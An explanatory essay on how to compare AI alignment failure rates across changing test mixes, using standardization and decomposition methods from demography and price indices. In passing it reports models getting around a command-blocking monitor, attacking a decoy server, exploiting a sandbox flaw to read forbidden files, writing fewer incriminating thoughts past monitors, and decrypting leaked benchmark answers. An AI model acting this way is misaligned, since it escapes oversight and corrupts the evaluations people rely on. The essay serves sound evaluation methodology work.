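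The revised study and the critique still reach different results for the March version. "Composite numbers" was too broad a category, because that version did well on random composites and badly on the critics' set. This may be because the critics used only composites without a factor below 30, whereas half of all whole numbers are even and therefore easy to rule out as primes.

Alignment tests can have the same problem. Chen and colleagues also posed 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% in March to 5% in June. The model could have become better at judging harmful requests, or it could have been refusing more requests of every kind. To distinguish these explanations, the mix also needs harmless requests, with their own category rate.

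### Fixed goods or a constant standard of living

Price statisticians have argued for decades over a similar choice. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) describes the traditional consumer price index as a cost-of-goods index, which tracks the cost of one fixed basket. A cost-of-living index tracks what people must spend to keep the same standard of living, even if they buy different things. The cost-of-living index usually rises more slowly, because people buy less of what has become expensive. In 1996 the Boskin commission, appointed by the US Congress, estimated that the official index was rising about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the cost of living.

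The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now aims to measure the cost of living, while admitting that its index only approximates it. Critics complained that allowing for substitution hides inflation by assuming that people put up with less. The Bureau replies that it aims to measure the cost of maintaining the same level of satisfaction.

AI users also substitute. Suppose they learn that the old model in the two-category example is bad at agent tasks and cut those tasks from 20% of their requests to 5%. The failure rate in use falls from 5.6% to 2.9%. This correctly reflects that users run into fewer failures, but the model hasn't improved, as a fixed basket would correctly show. Users have also given up some of the help they wanted. A true counterpart to a cost-of-living measure would have to count that loss, which is much harder to measure than a failure rate. The fixed basket is the better choice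 for judging whether the model changed.

A fixed basket needs replacing from time to time. *Breaking Down the Differences between the CPI-U and C-CPI-U* (Kurtzon, 2016) compares the main US price index with a version designed to approximate the cost of living. Most of the gap between them came from the main index's old weights, which held quantities constant for 36 months on average, and little came from the formula. People's use of AI probably changes faster than their shopping, so the age of the weights deserves at least as much attention as the formula for combining them.

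### How US death rates changed their standard

From 1943, US statisticians adjusted death rates to a standard population with the age structure of 1940. By the 1990s the country was much older, and federal and state agencies were using at least three different standards. The government decided to move everyone to the projected population of 2000, starting with deaths in 1999. In Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, the same deaths give these results under the two standards:

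| | 1940 standard | 2000 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people, 1995 | 503.9 | 918.5 |
| Change in the death rate, 1979–95 | −12.7% | −9.2% |
| Change in the cancer death rate, 1979–95 | −0.7% | +3.8% |
| Black death rate as a multiple of the white rate, 1995 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The new standard gives people aged 65 and over nearly twice as much weight, so the adjusted death rate almost doubled. The overall trend changed much less, because death rates had fallen in most age groups. Cancer deaths had fallen by a third among people under 25 and by a fifth among those aged 25 to 64, but had risen by 15% among older people, so whether overall cancer mortality rose or fell depended on the weights. The new standard also narrowed the gap between black and white Americans, because the gap was widest among the young, where the black death rate was double the white rate, and was only about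 10% among people over 65.

Anderson and Rosenberg write that no standard population is "correct", and that the only rule of thumb is that the standard should not be abnormal compared with the populations under study. Experts at a 1997 workshop found no compelling technical reason to drop the 1940 standard, but they recommended replacing it because there would be less confusion if everyone used a single, up-to-date standard.

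During the changeover, someone who compared the 1979 rate in an old report (577.1) with the 1995 rate in a new one (918.5) would have calculated a 59% rise in mortality over a period when it fell. The workshop therefore asked any agency that switched early to publish rates under both standards, and asked for a review of the standard at least every ten years. *Age-adjusted Death Rates* (Hoyert and Anderson, 2001) then provided trend data based on the 2000 standard, so that readers could compare earlier years with new ones.

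AI evaluators can do the same with little effort. They can publish each category's share with the score, keep the shares fixed for a stated period, and report the score under both the old and new shares when they change them. To recalculate older scores, they must also have kept the rate for each category, and readers can try a different mix only if those rates are public.

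## Splitting a change into a model part and a mix part

An evaluator who knows each model's category rates and the mix of each test can use simple arithmetic to split a change in the crude rate into a model effect, which comes from changes in the category rates, and a mix effect, which comes from changes in the category shares. In the two-category example, the crude rate rose from 5.6% to 8.0%, although the new model failed less often at both ordinary requests (1%, down from 2%) and agent tasks (15%, down from 20%). The mix effect must therefore have raised the crude rate by more than the model effect lowered it.

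### Direct and indirect standardization

Direct standardization applies both models' category rates to one standard mix. For each model, the evaluator multiplies the rate in each category by that category's share of the standard mix and adds the results. With the old test's mix as the standard, the new model's standardized rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%.

| Standard mix | Old model | New model | Change |
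|---|---|---|---|
| Old test (80% ordinary, 20% agent) | 5.6% | 3.8% | −1.8 points |
| New test (50% ordinary, 50% agent) | 11.0% | 8.0% | −3.0 points |

Both comparisons show an improvement, but it is larger under the new mix because the new model gained 5 points on agent tasks and only 1 point on ordinary requests. Which figure to use depends on what the score is meant to represent.

Direct standardization needs the new model's failure rate in every category, but sometimes a developer publishes only an overall rate, or a category has so few items that its rate is mostly noise. Indirect standardization needs only the number of items in each category and the new model's total number of failures. The evaluator compares that total with the number of failures the old model would have had on the new test. Out of 1,000 items, the old model would have failed 2% of 500 ordinary requests and 20%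 of 500 agent tasks, or 10 + 100 = 110 items. The new model failed 80, so the ratio is 80/110 = 0.727, or about 27% fewer failures than expected. The manual page for *dstdize*, which covers both methods in the statistics package Stata, also lists the old crude rate as an input for indirect standardization. Multiplying that rate by the ratio gives an indirectly standardized rate, here 0.727 × 5.6% = 4.1%.

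The ratio is safe for comparing one new model with one old one, but not for ranking several new models, because each ratio depends on the mix of items in the test that the model took. On a test with only 5% agent tasks, the same new model would have 17 failures per 1,000 items and the old model would have 29, a ratio of 0.586. A reader who thought 0.586 and 0.727 belonged to two different new models would conclude that the one with 0.586 was safer, even though both ratios are for the same model.

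### Kitagawa's two parts

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method in 1955 that gives both effects at once and makes them add up to the crude change. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. Let s and r be a category's share and failure rate in the old measurement, and s′ and r′ the same quantities in the new one. For each category,

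s′r′ − sr = ½(s + s′)(r′ − r) + ½(r + r′)(s′ − s)

This holds because, if you multiply out the right-hand side, the terms sr′ and s′r each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancel. Summed over all categories, the left-hand side is the change in the crude rate, the first term on the right is the model effect (average shares times changes in rates), and the second is the mix effect (average rates times changes in shares).

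| | Average share | Change in rate | Model effect | Average rate | Change in share | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 65% | −1 | −0.65 | 1.5% | −30 | −0.45 |
| Agent tasks | 35% | −5 | −1.75 | 17.5% | +30 | +5.25 |
| Total | | | −2.4 | | | +4.8 |

The improvement in the model lowered the crude rate by 2.4 points and the extra agent tasks raised it by 4.8, which together give the observed rise of 2.4. Direct standardization would give the same model effect with a standard mix of 65% ordinary requests and 35% agent tasks, halfway between the mixes of the two tests.

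The lines of the model effect are easy to interpret. Agent tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 2.4 points of improvement. The lines of the mix effect mean much less, because one category's share can only grow if another's shrinks. If both models had failed 10 points more often in both categories, the total mix effect would still be +4.8, but its lines would become −3.45 and +8.25. Percentages are also a poor way to report the split when the parts have opposite signs. Here, the model effect would be −100% of the change and the mix effect +200%.

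Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and the rates, not data on individual cases. An outsider can therefore apply it to any two system cards that publish both.

### The interaction term

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version. It measures the changed rates at the old shares and the changed shares at the old rates, and puts whatever is left into an interaction term, the sum over categories of (s′ − s)(r′ − r). In the example:

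- Changed rates at the old shares give −1.8 points.
- Changed shares at the old rates give +5.4 points.
- The interaction is −1.2 points, made up of −1.5 for agent tasks and +0.3 for ordinary requests.

The interaction is negative because the new model improved most on the tasks that became more common. The two-part version adds half of the −1.2 interaction to each effect, which changes −1.8 to −2.4 and +5.4 to +4.8.

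Analysts disagree about whether to report the interaction as a separate term. The case for doing so is that the −1.2 exists only because both the rates and the shares changed, so any rule for dividing it between them is a convention. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a separate term, splitting changes in how exposed jobs are to AI into reallocation between kinds of job, redesign within them, and an interaction. The case against is that someone who wants to know whether the model improved can do little with a number that belongs to neither the model nor the mix. The interaction's sign also depends on which shares and rates are used as the base. With the new ones, the three parts are −3.0, +4.2 and +1.2.

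The choice matters most when the two groups differ a lot. Li (2017), in *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method*, uses survey data on whether women want more children. Of women with one child, 72.1% want more, compared with 11.5% of women with four or more, but the first group is also much younger. Li splits the interaction equally and attributes 23.1 points of the 60.6-point gap to age. The same table gives 13.7 points (23% of the gap) if we use only the rates of the women with four or more children, and 32.5 points (54%) if we use only the rates of the women with one.

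The model effect can even change sign depending on which mix is used. Suppose the new model in our example had failed 5% of ordinary requests instead of 1%, making it worse than the old model at ordinary requests but better at agent tasks. The model effect would be +1.4 points under the old mix and −1.0 under the new one. Kitagawa's average would be +0.2, which a reader would take to mean that hardly anything had changed.

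Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in hospital data. They compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of one dataset, and split each gap into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a remainder. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 of the subsets, depending on whether men or women served as the reference group. With a pretrained transformer, this happened in 76. Most of the reversals could have been noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. But they also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data, so a larger test would not rule them out. They recommend always reporting the results for both reference groups, and they object to averaging the two because it hides disagreements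 between them.

For an alignment metric, that means publishing −1.8 and −3.0 alongside the average of −2.4. The average is a fair summary if both ends of the range have the same sign. If the signs differ, the model got better in some categories and worse in others, and the category rates should replace the single figure.

### Several factors, and the problem of order

Das Gupta (1993) extended Kitagawa's approach to any number of factors in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau. His method suits cases where the grader has changed along with the model and the mix.

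So far the example has treated the grader's marks as correct. Suppose instead that the old model really failed 25% of agent tasks and the grader caught 80% of those failures, which gives the recorded rate of 20%. The new model really fails 20%, but its failures are subtler and the grader catches only 75% of them, which gives the recorded 15%. Recorded agent failures as a share of all test items are then the product of agent tasks' share of the items, the model's true failure rate on those tasks, and the fraction of failures the grader catches.

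| | Old | New | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are agent tasks | 20% | 50% | +5.24 points |
| True failure rate on agent tasks | 25% | 20% | −1.35 points |
| Share of failures the grader catches | 80% | 75% | −0.39 points |
| Recorded agent failures, out of all items | 4.0% | 7.5% | +3.50 points |

One way to get such contributions is to switch the factors from old to new one at a time and record how far the product moves at each step, but the results depend on the order. If the true failure rate changes first, that step lowers the product by 0.8 points. If it changes after the share of agent tasks has risen to 50%, the step lowers the product by 2.0 points, because the improvement then applies to more tasks. An evaluator could therefore make the new model look better by choosing the second order.

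Das Gupta's solution gives the same answer whatever order the evaluator lists the factors in. For three factors A, B and C, with primes for the new values, the contribution of A is

(A′ − A) × [(BC + B′C′)/3 + (BC′ + B′C)/6]

*Trends in Deaths Attributable to Smoking* uses this formula to separate the effects of population growth, ageing and changed death rates. The formula gives the same result as averaging over all six orders in which the three factors can be changed. The weights in Li's general formula are those of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that also averages over every order, although Li describes the method as different from it. With two factors, each weight is one half, as in Kitagawa's method.

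The number of orders grows quickly, to 120 for five factors, but software handles this easily. Li's program splits the fall in South Korea's fertility rate between 1960 and 1970, from 6.13 to 4.05 children per woman, into five parts. Less marriage accounts for −1.09, more contraception for −1.23, more abortion for −0.73, shorter breastfeeding for +0.84 and higher underlying fertility for +0.13.

### The regression version

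In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression method for studying wage gaps. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, neither knew of the other's work or of Kitagawa's. The analyst fits a separate regression to each group, then splits the gap in average wages into a part due to different characteristics, such as experience, and a part due to different coefficients, such as how much wages rise with each year of experience. Economists call these the explained and unexplained parts. In an alignment comparison, they correspond to the mix effect and the model effect.

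Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is a yes or no (here, fail or pass), every characteristic is a category, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Each coefficient is then a category rate, and the average of each category's indicator is its share. The analyst still has to choose reference coefficients. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the usual options: one group's coefficients, the other's, or the average of the two. In our example, these give mix effects of +5.4, +4.2 and +4.8.

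Regression is useful when items differ in several ways at once. Seven categories, five languages and three conversation lengths make 105 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items would average fewer than ten per combination. A simple regression needs only 13 coefficients, but it assumes that switching from English to Hindi, for example, adds the same number of points to the failure rate in every category. If that assumption is wrong, the regression misjudges how a model would have done on the other test's mix, and that error raises one of the two effects and lowers the other by the same amount.

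The word "explained" can mislead. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, an earlier version of their article, quote a warning from Kitagawa's paper that a difference between two crude rates is unlike the variance in a regression, which the analyst explains more fully by adding variables. Adding a variable can make the mix effect grow, shrink or change sign. In our example, the mix already "explains" twice the change that occurred.

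### Shifts in inputs and shifts in outcomes

Machine-learning researchers use a similar split to find out why a model does worse on new data than on its training data. They distinguish a shift in the inputs from a shift in the outcomes given the inputs. The model usually stays the same in their work while the world changes, but in an alignment comparison the model itself changes, so the second kind of shift includes the model effect.

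Some inputs may occur in only one of the two datasets, so there is nothing to compare them with. To handle this, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, define a shared mix that gives most weight to inputs common in both. If a kind of input has share p in one dataset and q in the other, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is zero if either share is zero. They first move from the old mix to the shared mix, then switch from the old outcomes to the new ones while keeping the shared mix fixed, and finally move to the new mix. In the two-category example, the shared mix is 68% ordinary requests and 32% agent tasks, and the three steps are +2.1, −2.3 and +2.6 points. The middle step is the model effect, which lies between the −1.8 and −3.0 points obtained by direct standardization.

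In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. They split the loss into three parts:

| Source of the loss in accuracy | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard cases that both states share | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| A changed link between people's characteristics and employment | 6.29 | 0.97 |
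| Kinds of people rare or absent in West Virginia | 1.35 | 0.68 |

So most of the loss appeared to come from a changed relationship, and little from a different population. But the researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. Marylanders tend to have more education than West Virginians, and education affects employment. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relationship was largely a difference in mix that the recorded characteristics didn't capture.

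Later work tries to make the split more detailed. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, argue that two totals suggest only a few possible remedies, so they also estimate how much each variable contributes to each total. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The average drop is small but could hide serious harm to one group of patients, so their method tests whether accuracy has got much worse for any sizeable subgroup. *TRACE* (2026) deals with the replacement of one model by another, which is closer to the alignment case. But it gives only an upper limit on the size of the change, and its parts don't add up to the change itself.

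### Changes hidden inside a category

The education example has a direct counterpart in alignment testing. Suppose the agent tasks in the two-category example are either routine, where the user has made clear what the agent may do, or risky, where the permission is ambiguous. Half of the old test's agent tasks were risky, but only a fifth of the new test's are.

| | Old: share of all items | Old: failure rate | New: share of all items | New: failure rate |
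|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Routine agent tasks | 10% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Risky agent tasks | 10% | 35% | 10% | 43% |
| Crude rate | | 5.6% | | 8.0% |

These figures are consistent with everything in the original table. The old model still fails 20% of agent tasks overall, and the new model 15%. But the new model is worse at both kinds of agent task, and only looked better because its agent tasks were easier. Kitagawa's formula now gives a model effect of −0.65 + 0.75 + 0.80 = +0.9 points and a mix effect of +1.5. With two categories the model effect was −2.4, so the finer split has turned an improvement into a deterioration. This reversal doesn't depend on the reference mix, since the model effect is +0.3 under the old shares and +1.5 under the new ones. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions add up exactly to the crude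 change of +2.4.

A category can also hide opposite changes when the mix inside it stays the same. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small language models to show less gender bias and then checked them for other biases. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of its questions give enough information to identify the right person. The other half are ambiguous, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are the failure rates on questions about physical appearance:

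| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 42.4% | 56.7% |
| Clear questions | 32.1% | 11.8% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 34.3% |

Overall the model improved by 3 points, but it picked someone much more often when it had no evidence, which is arguably the most important behaviour for a bias test to catch. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, although it is not a full reversal because the model improved on the clear questions. The overall improvement depends on BBQ's equal split between ambiguous and clear questions. If more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous, the same two sets of answers would have shown a decline.

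Splitting categories further leaves fewer items in each, and an evaluator who tries enough splits will probably find one that gives the preferred answer. Singh and colleagues have an expert decide in advance how large a subgroup and a change must be to count. An evaluator could do the same and also fix the categories before looking at the results.

The categories should describe the item as it was before the model responded. "Conversations longer than ten turns" is a bad category in a test with simulated users, because the model's behaviour affects how long the conversation lasts. If a new model provokes more arguments, and arguments are longer and more likely to end in a failure, the split will count part of the model's deterioration as a change in the mix.

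### Categories that change between rounds

Kitagawa's formula requires a failure rate for every category in both rounds. Suppose the evaluator reports some of the new test's agent tasks under a new heading, "computer use". The new test then has 50% ordinary requests with a failure rate of 1%, 40% agent tasks with 12.5%, and 10% computer use with 25%. The crude rate is still 8.0%, but the old test has no failure rate for computer use.

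If the evaluator leaves that row out, the two matching categories account for a change of −0.1 points. The other 2.5 points belong to neither effect, so the two effects no longer add up to the total change. Entering zero for the old model's missing rate makes them add up, but it implies that the old model never failed at computer use. It also reduces the measured improvement from 2.4 points to 1.65. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point that a shift in outcomes given inputs has no definite value where two datasets don't overlap.

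The simplest fix is to merge the new category back into the one it came from, which restores the −2.4. If the tasks fit none of the old test's categories, the evaluator can report their 2.5 points as a separate third part or run the old model on them.

It is harder to notice when the names stay the same but the rule for sorting items changes. Take the old model and the old 1,000 items, and suppose the evaluator decides that 100 ordinary requests involving a web search should count as agent tasks. The model had failed 6 of them. Moving them changes the table as follows:

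| | Before: failures/items | Before: rate | After: failures/items | After: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 16/800 | 2.0% | 10/700 | 1.4% |
| Agent tasks | 40/200 | 20.0% | 46/300 | 15.3% |
| All items | 56/1,000 | 5.6% | 56/1,000 | 5.6% |

Although no response has changed, both category rates have fallen because the items that switched category were harder than the average ordinary request and easier than the average agent task. Kitagawa's formula gives a model effect of −1.6 points and a mix effect of +1.6, so a reader would conclude that a better model had faced a harder test. To prevent this, the evaluator should sort both rounds' items by the same rule before doing any arithmetic.

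### Arithmetic and cause

The calculation divides a difference into a "model effect" and a "mix effect", but it doesn't show what caused either one. Anything that changes the category rates ends up in the model effect. For instance, OpenAI's confirmation policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate by 10.8 points without changing the model, and a decomposition would count the whole drop as a model effect.

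Epidemiologists who use the method run into the same difficulty. *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023* splits changes in the number of cases and deaths into population growth, ageing and changes in the rates at each age. It describes the rate part as purely mathematical and says that it may reflect better detection or registration as well as changes in exposure or treatment. Similarly, a new grader can change an alignment metric even when the model's behavior stays the same.

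The mix effect can also mislead if the shares come from real use. People may give a new model more agent tasks because it has become better at them. The failure rate in use then rises, and the decomposition attributes the rise to the mix, even though the model's improvement caused the shift. This can't happen in a test whose shares the evaluator fixes in advance.

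## Running old and new models on the same items

Splitting a change into a model effect and a mix effect is only as reliable as the categories used. In the two-category example, separating the agent tasks into routine and risky ones showed that an apparent improvement was a deterioration. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by running both models on the same items, because the two test sets are then identical in every respect, including features that nobody thought to record.

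### Backfilling and freezing

After a test set changes, an evaluator can run the old and new models on the same items either by running the old model on the new set (backfilling) or by keeping the old set and running the new model on it (freezing).

In the routine-and-risky version of the example, the new model would have failed 5.9% of the old set, compared with 5.6% for the old model. The old model would have failed 6.5% of the new set, compared with 8.0% for the new model. Either rerun would have shown that the new model was worse, even if the evaluator had never thought to separate routine tasks from risky ones.

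The two methods can give different answers. In the made-up MLE-bench figures from Inspect Evals, backfilling GPT-4o gives GPT-5 a gain of 3.5 points. Freezing the test at version 3 gives GPT-5 a score of 94.0%, a gain of 3.1 points, although either gain could be noise.

Backfilling and freezing also differ in cost. If a results table keeps four older models and the test changes with every release, backfilling takes four extra runs per release and freezing takes one. Each run can be expensive for agent tests. Backfilling also requires that the old models still run, while freezing requires the old items, grader and software. Each backfill makes the older models' published scores obsolete, so readers need to know which table is current.

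In September 2026, OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the GPT-6 Astra system card. It had slightly updated five of its alignment tests, so it also published new scores for the older models. In one test, a second model blocks a command that a coding agent tries to run, and the agent fails if it retries the command or gets around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time on the original version and 7.3% on the updated one. In another test, the agent can attack a decoy server instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 55.4% on the original version and 59.6% on the updated one. Some of this may be chance, but comparing a new model's updated score with GPT-5.6 Sol's original score would have misstated the difference between the models by about 2 points on the first test and 4 on the second.

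Old and new models have to be tested in the same environment as well as on the same items. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes an incident during outside testing. Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test's sandbox (the sealed-off computer it was working in) to read files it should not have seen. The tester searched its records, found that Fable 5 had done the same, and fixed the flaw. Claude Opus 5 took the test after the fix, so Anthropic has no evidence of whether it would have used the flaw.

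### Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher

Price statisticians have names for these two comparisons. A Laspeyres index prices the first period's basket of goods in both periods, and a Paasche index does the same with the latest basket. For an alignment metric, a category's failure rate takes the place of a price and its share of the items takes the place of a quantity. With s and r for the old shares and rates, and s′ and r′ for the new ones, the indices are

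Laspeyres: L = Σ s r′ / Σ s r

Paasche: P = Σ s′ r′ / Σ s′ r

Fisher: F = √(L × P)

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the other two. A value below 1 means that the new model fails less often. In the original two-category example:

| Index | Items used | Old model | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (freezing) | Old set, 80% ordinary and 20% agent | 5.6% | 3.8% | 0.679 |
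| Paasche (backfilling) | New set, 50% of each | 11.0% | 8.0% | 0.727 |
| Fisher | Both | | | 0.70 |

The new model has about 32% fewer failures on the old set and 27% fewer on the new set. The Paasche figure is 80/110, the same as the result from indirect standardization.

The Laspeyres index, which uses the old items, is lower here than the Paasche index, which uses the new ones, because the test shifted towards agent tasks, where failures fell by a quarter, and away from ordinary requests, where they halved. With consumer prices, substitution usually makes the Laspeyres index higher. Measured in percentage points, however, the improvement is larger on the new set (3.0) than on the old one (1.8). A developer could therefore make either set show the larger improvement by choosing to report a ratio or a difference, which is a good reason to publish both models' failure rates along with the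 ratio.

The Fisher index is symmetric between the two models. If we swap them, it becomes 1.42, the reciprocal of 0.70. The Laspeyres index isn't symmetric, because swapping the models also swaps the basket. It becomes 11.0/8.0 = 1.375, whereas the reciprocal of its original value, 0.679, is 1.47.

Fisher's index, like Kitagawa's average, can hide a disagreement between the two indexes it combines. In the variant where the new model fails 5% of ordinary requests, the Laspeyres index is 1.25 and the Paasche index is 0.91, but the Fisher index is an unremarkable 1.07.

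### What an evaluator can hold fixed

"The same items" can mean several things, depending on how much of each conversation the evaluator fixes in advance.

| Held fixed | Free to vary | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | The response | Questions and single requests |
| A conversation up to its last turn | The last turn, including any tool calls | Replaying real use |
| A description of a scenario | The whole conversation | Problems that take many turns to appear |

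In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used fixed prompts to see how much scores change from one generation of a model to the next. They ran three successive generations from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) under one protocol. The tests covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals, and all twelve models got the same 200 items per test.

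Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. Sampling noise alone would have produced an average change of roughly 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 were declines. On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, successive Qwen models scored 40.7%, 65.0% and 43.0%, so a buyer could not safely assume that a newer Qwen would be at least as good as the one before.

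These numbers come from small models, with at most 12 billion parameters, and from non-standard versions of four of the five tests, but they give a sense of scale. GPT-5.1's failure rate on violence rose by 13 points in five months, apparently because OpenAI had changed the test. That rise is larger than the average shift between whole generations here. Fan and colleagues did not keep the models' answers to individual items, so they lost one of the main benefits of a fixed set, the ability to see exactly which items went from pass to fail.

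OpenAI simulated a deployment of Astra by applying the method of its ChatGPT simulations to coding. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn. Since a turn can contain many tool calls, another language model imitated the tools, and that model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's files.

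A monitor graded every turn on OpenAI's 0–4 severity scale. Level 3 covers actions that would surprise and anger a reasonable user, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |

Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than Sol, but the counts are small, so we need to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so it did not improve in every category.

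OpenAI later repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Sol on 50,319 tasks. GPT-6 Sol had 42 severe flags (0.083%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66 (0.131%), close to its earlier rate of 0.135%. The second set may consist largely of tasks from the first. It has 93% as many tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 90% as many severe flags on it. If the sets do overlap that much, GPT-5.6 Sol's similar rates are weak evidence that the measurement would repeat on fresh tasks. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was run in both rounds, an evaluator could use its results to link them.

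In the replayed conversations, other models wrote the earlier turns, so Astra was continuing work it might have done differently from the start. If a model tends to create problems early in a task, a test of the final turn will miss those problems. Each model also had its own system prompt, so the comparison covers the model and its prompt together.

The monitor is a bigger worry. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating thoughts. The monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's failures than of Sol's. This would explain the whole difference only if its catch rate for Astra were less than half its catch rate for Sol (34/73 is 47%). That would be a large drop, but the card's other findings on monitoring make it hard to rule out.

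Anthropic holds much less constant in its automated behavioral audit, which starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand. They cover attempted misuse, chances for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work. A language model acting as the investigator reads a scenario and improvises. It can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, write part of the tested model's responses, or rewind the conversation and try something else. In many sessions it can also give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scores the result on several dozen kinds of behavior.

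Two models given the same scenario may end up in different conversations. This is partly intentional, because an investigator that adapts can find weaknesses that a fixed prompt would miss. It also adds noise, which Anthropic reduces by averaging over about 4,100 sessions per model. For the September card, Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it without safeguards acted as investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge. If a later audit uses a more skilful investigator, every model will probably look worse.

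The scores also depend heavily on the list of scenarios. The judge scores every session on every behaviour that could apply, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Adding office scenarios would lower the average score for sexual content even if the models hadn't changed. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, and those comparisons are valid only if all the models were tested on the same list.

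### Does Anthropic rerun its older models?

When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used about 1,150 scenarios and ran about 2,300 sessions per model, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method at that time. By September both numbers had nearly doubled. Anthropic also seeded some of the September scenarios with real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless, which should make the test harder.

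The September charts nevertheless report about 4,100 sessions for every model shown, including Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 from June and Opus 5 from July. If the list grew after June, Anthropic must have rerun at least some of these models. The use of Mythos 5 as judge and investigator also suggests reruns. Reruns are the most likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't mention them in its description of the audit, and the list may already have been this long by June.

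The November card for Mythos 5.2 is consistent with this pattern but doesn't confirm it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives figures for Mythos 5.2 and three older models on a single measure taken from audit transcripts. Anthropic could have produced the older figures by running the models again or by scoring stored transcripts.

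The headline result is that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5. This regression is probably real if both models faced the September scenarios, but if Opus 5's score dates from an easier list in July, the harder scenarios could explain it. The earlier card may offer a clue, since Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 in July. A changed score for any of the three would show that Anthropic had measured that model again.

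Elsewhere in the September card, Anthropic explains how it compared how often Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 think about how their work will be graded. It took tasks from 16 coding environments, collected fresh responses from Opus 5 on the tasks Mythos 5.1 had done, and had one judge grade both models' responses. A similar description of the audit would remove the doubt about how it compared models.

### How a fixed set ages

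A frozen set gets less useful over time, for several reasons.

**Saturation.** A saturated set, like OpenAI's old Standard evaluation, can't distinguish recent models. Two models that each pass all 200 items could have true failure rates of 0.1% and 1.4%, since a model with a 1.4% rate has about a 6% chance of a perfect score. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to redirect the model, because recent models saturate them. It also thinks HealthBench, its test of health answers, is close to the point where only noise separates the best models. A saturated set may still be worth keeping because it can reveal a large regression.

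Test items and their answers leak online, so a newer model can be trained on them or find them during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software code. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

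Leakage biases a frozen comparison toward the newer model, because the items have had more time to get into its training data. Backfilling on a newly written set avoids this. OpenAI built the test with the blocked command after it finished training Astra, so neither Astra nor the older Sol could have trained on it. An evaluator who has run both models on both sets can also check for leakage. If the new model's advantage is much greater on the old items than on new ones of the same kind, its training data may have included the old ones.

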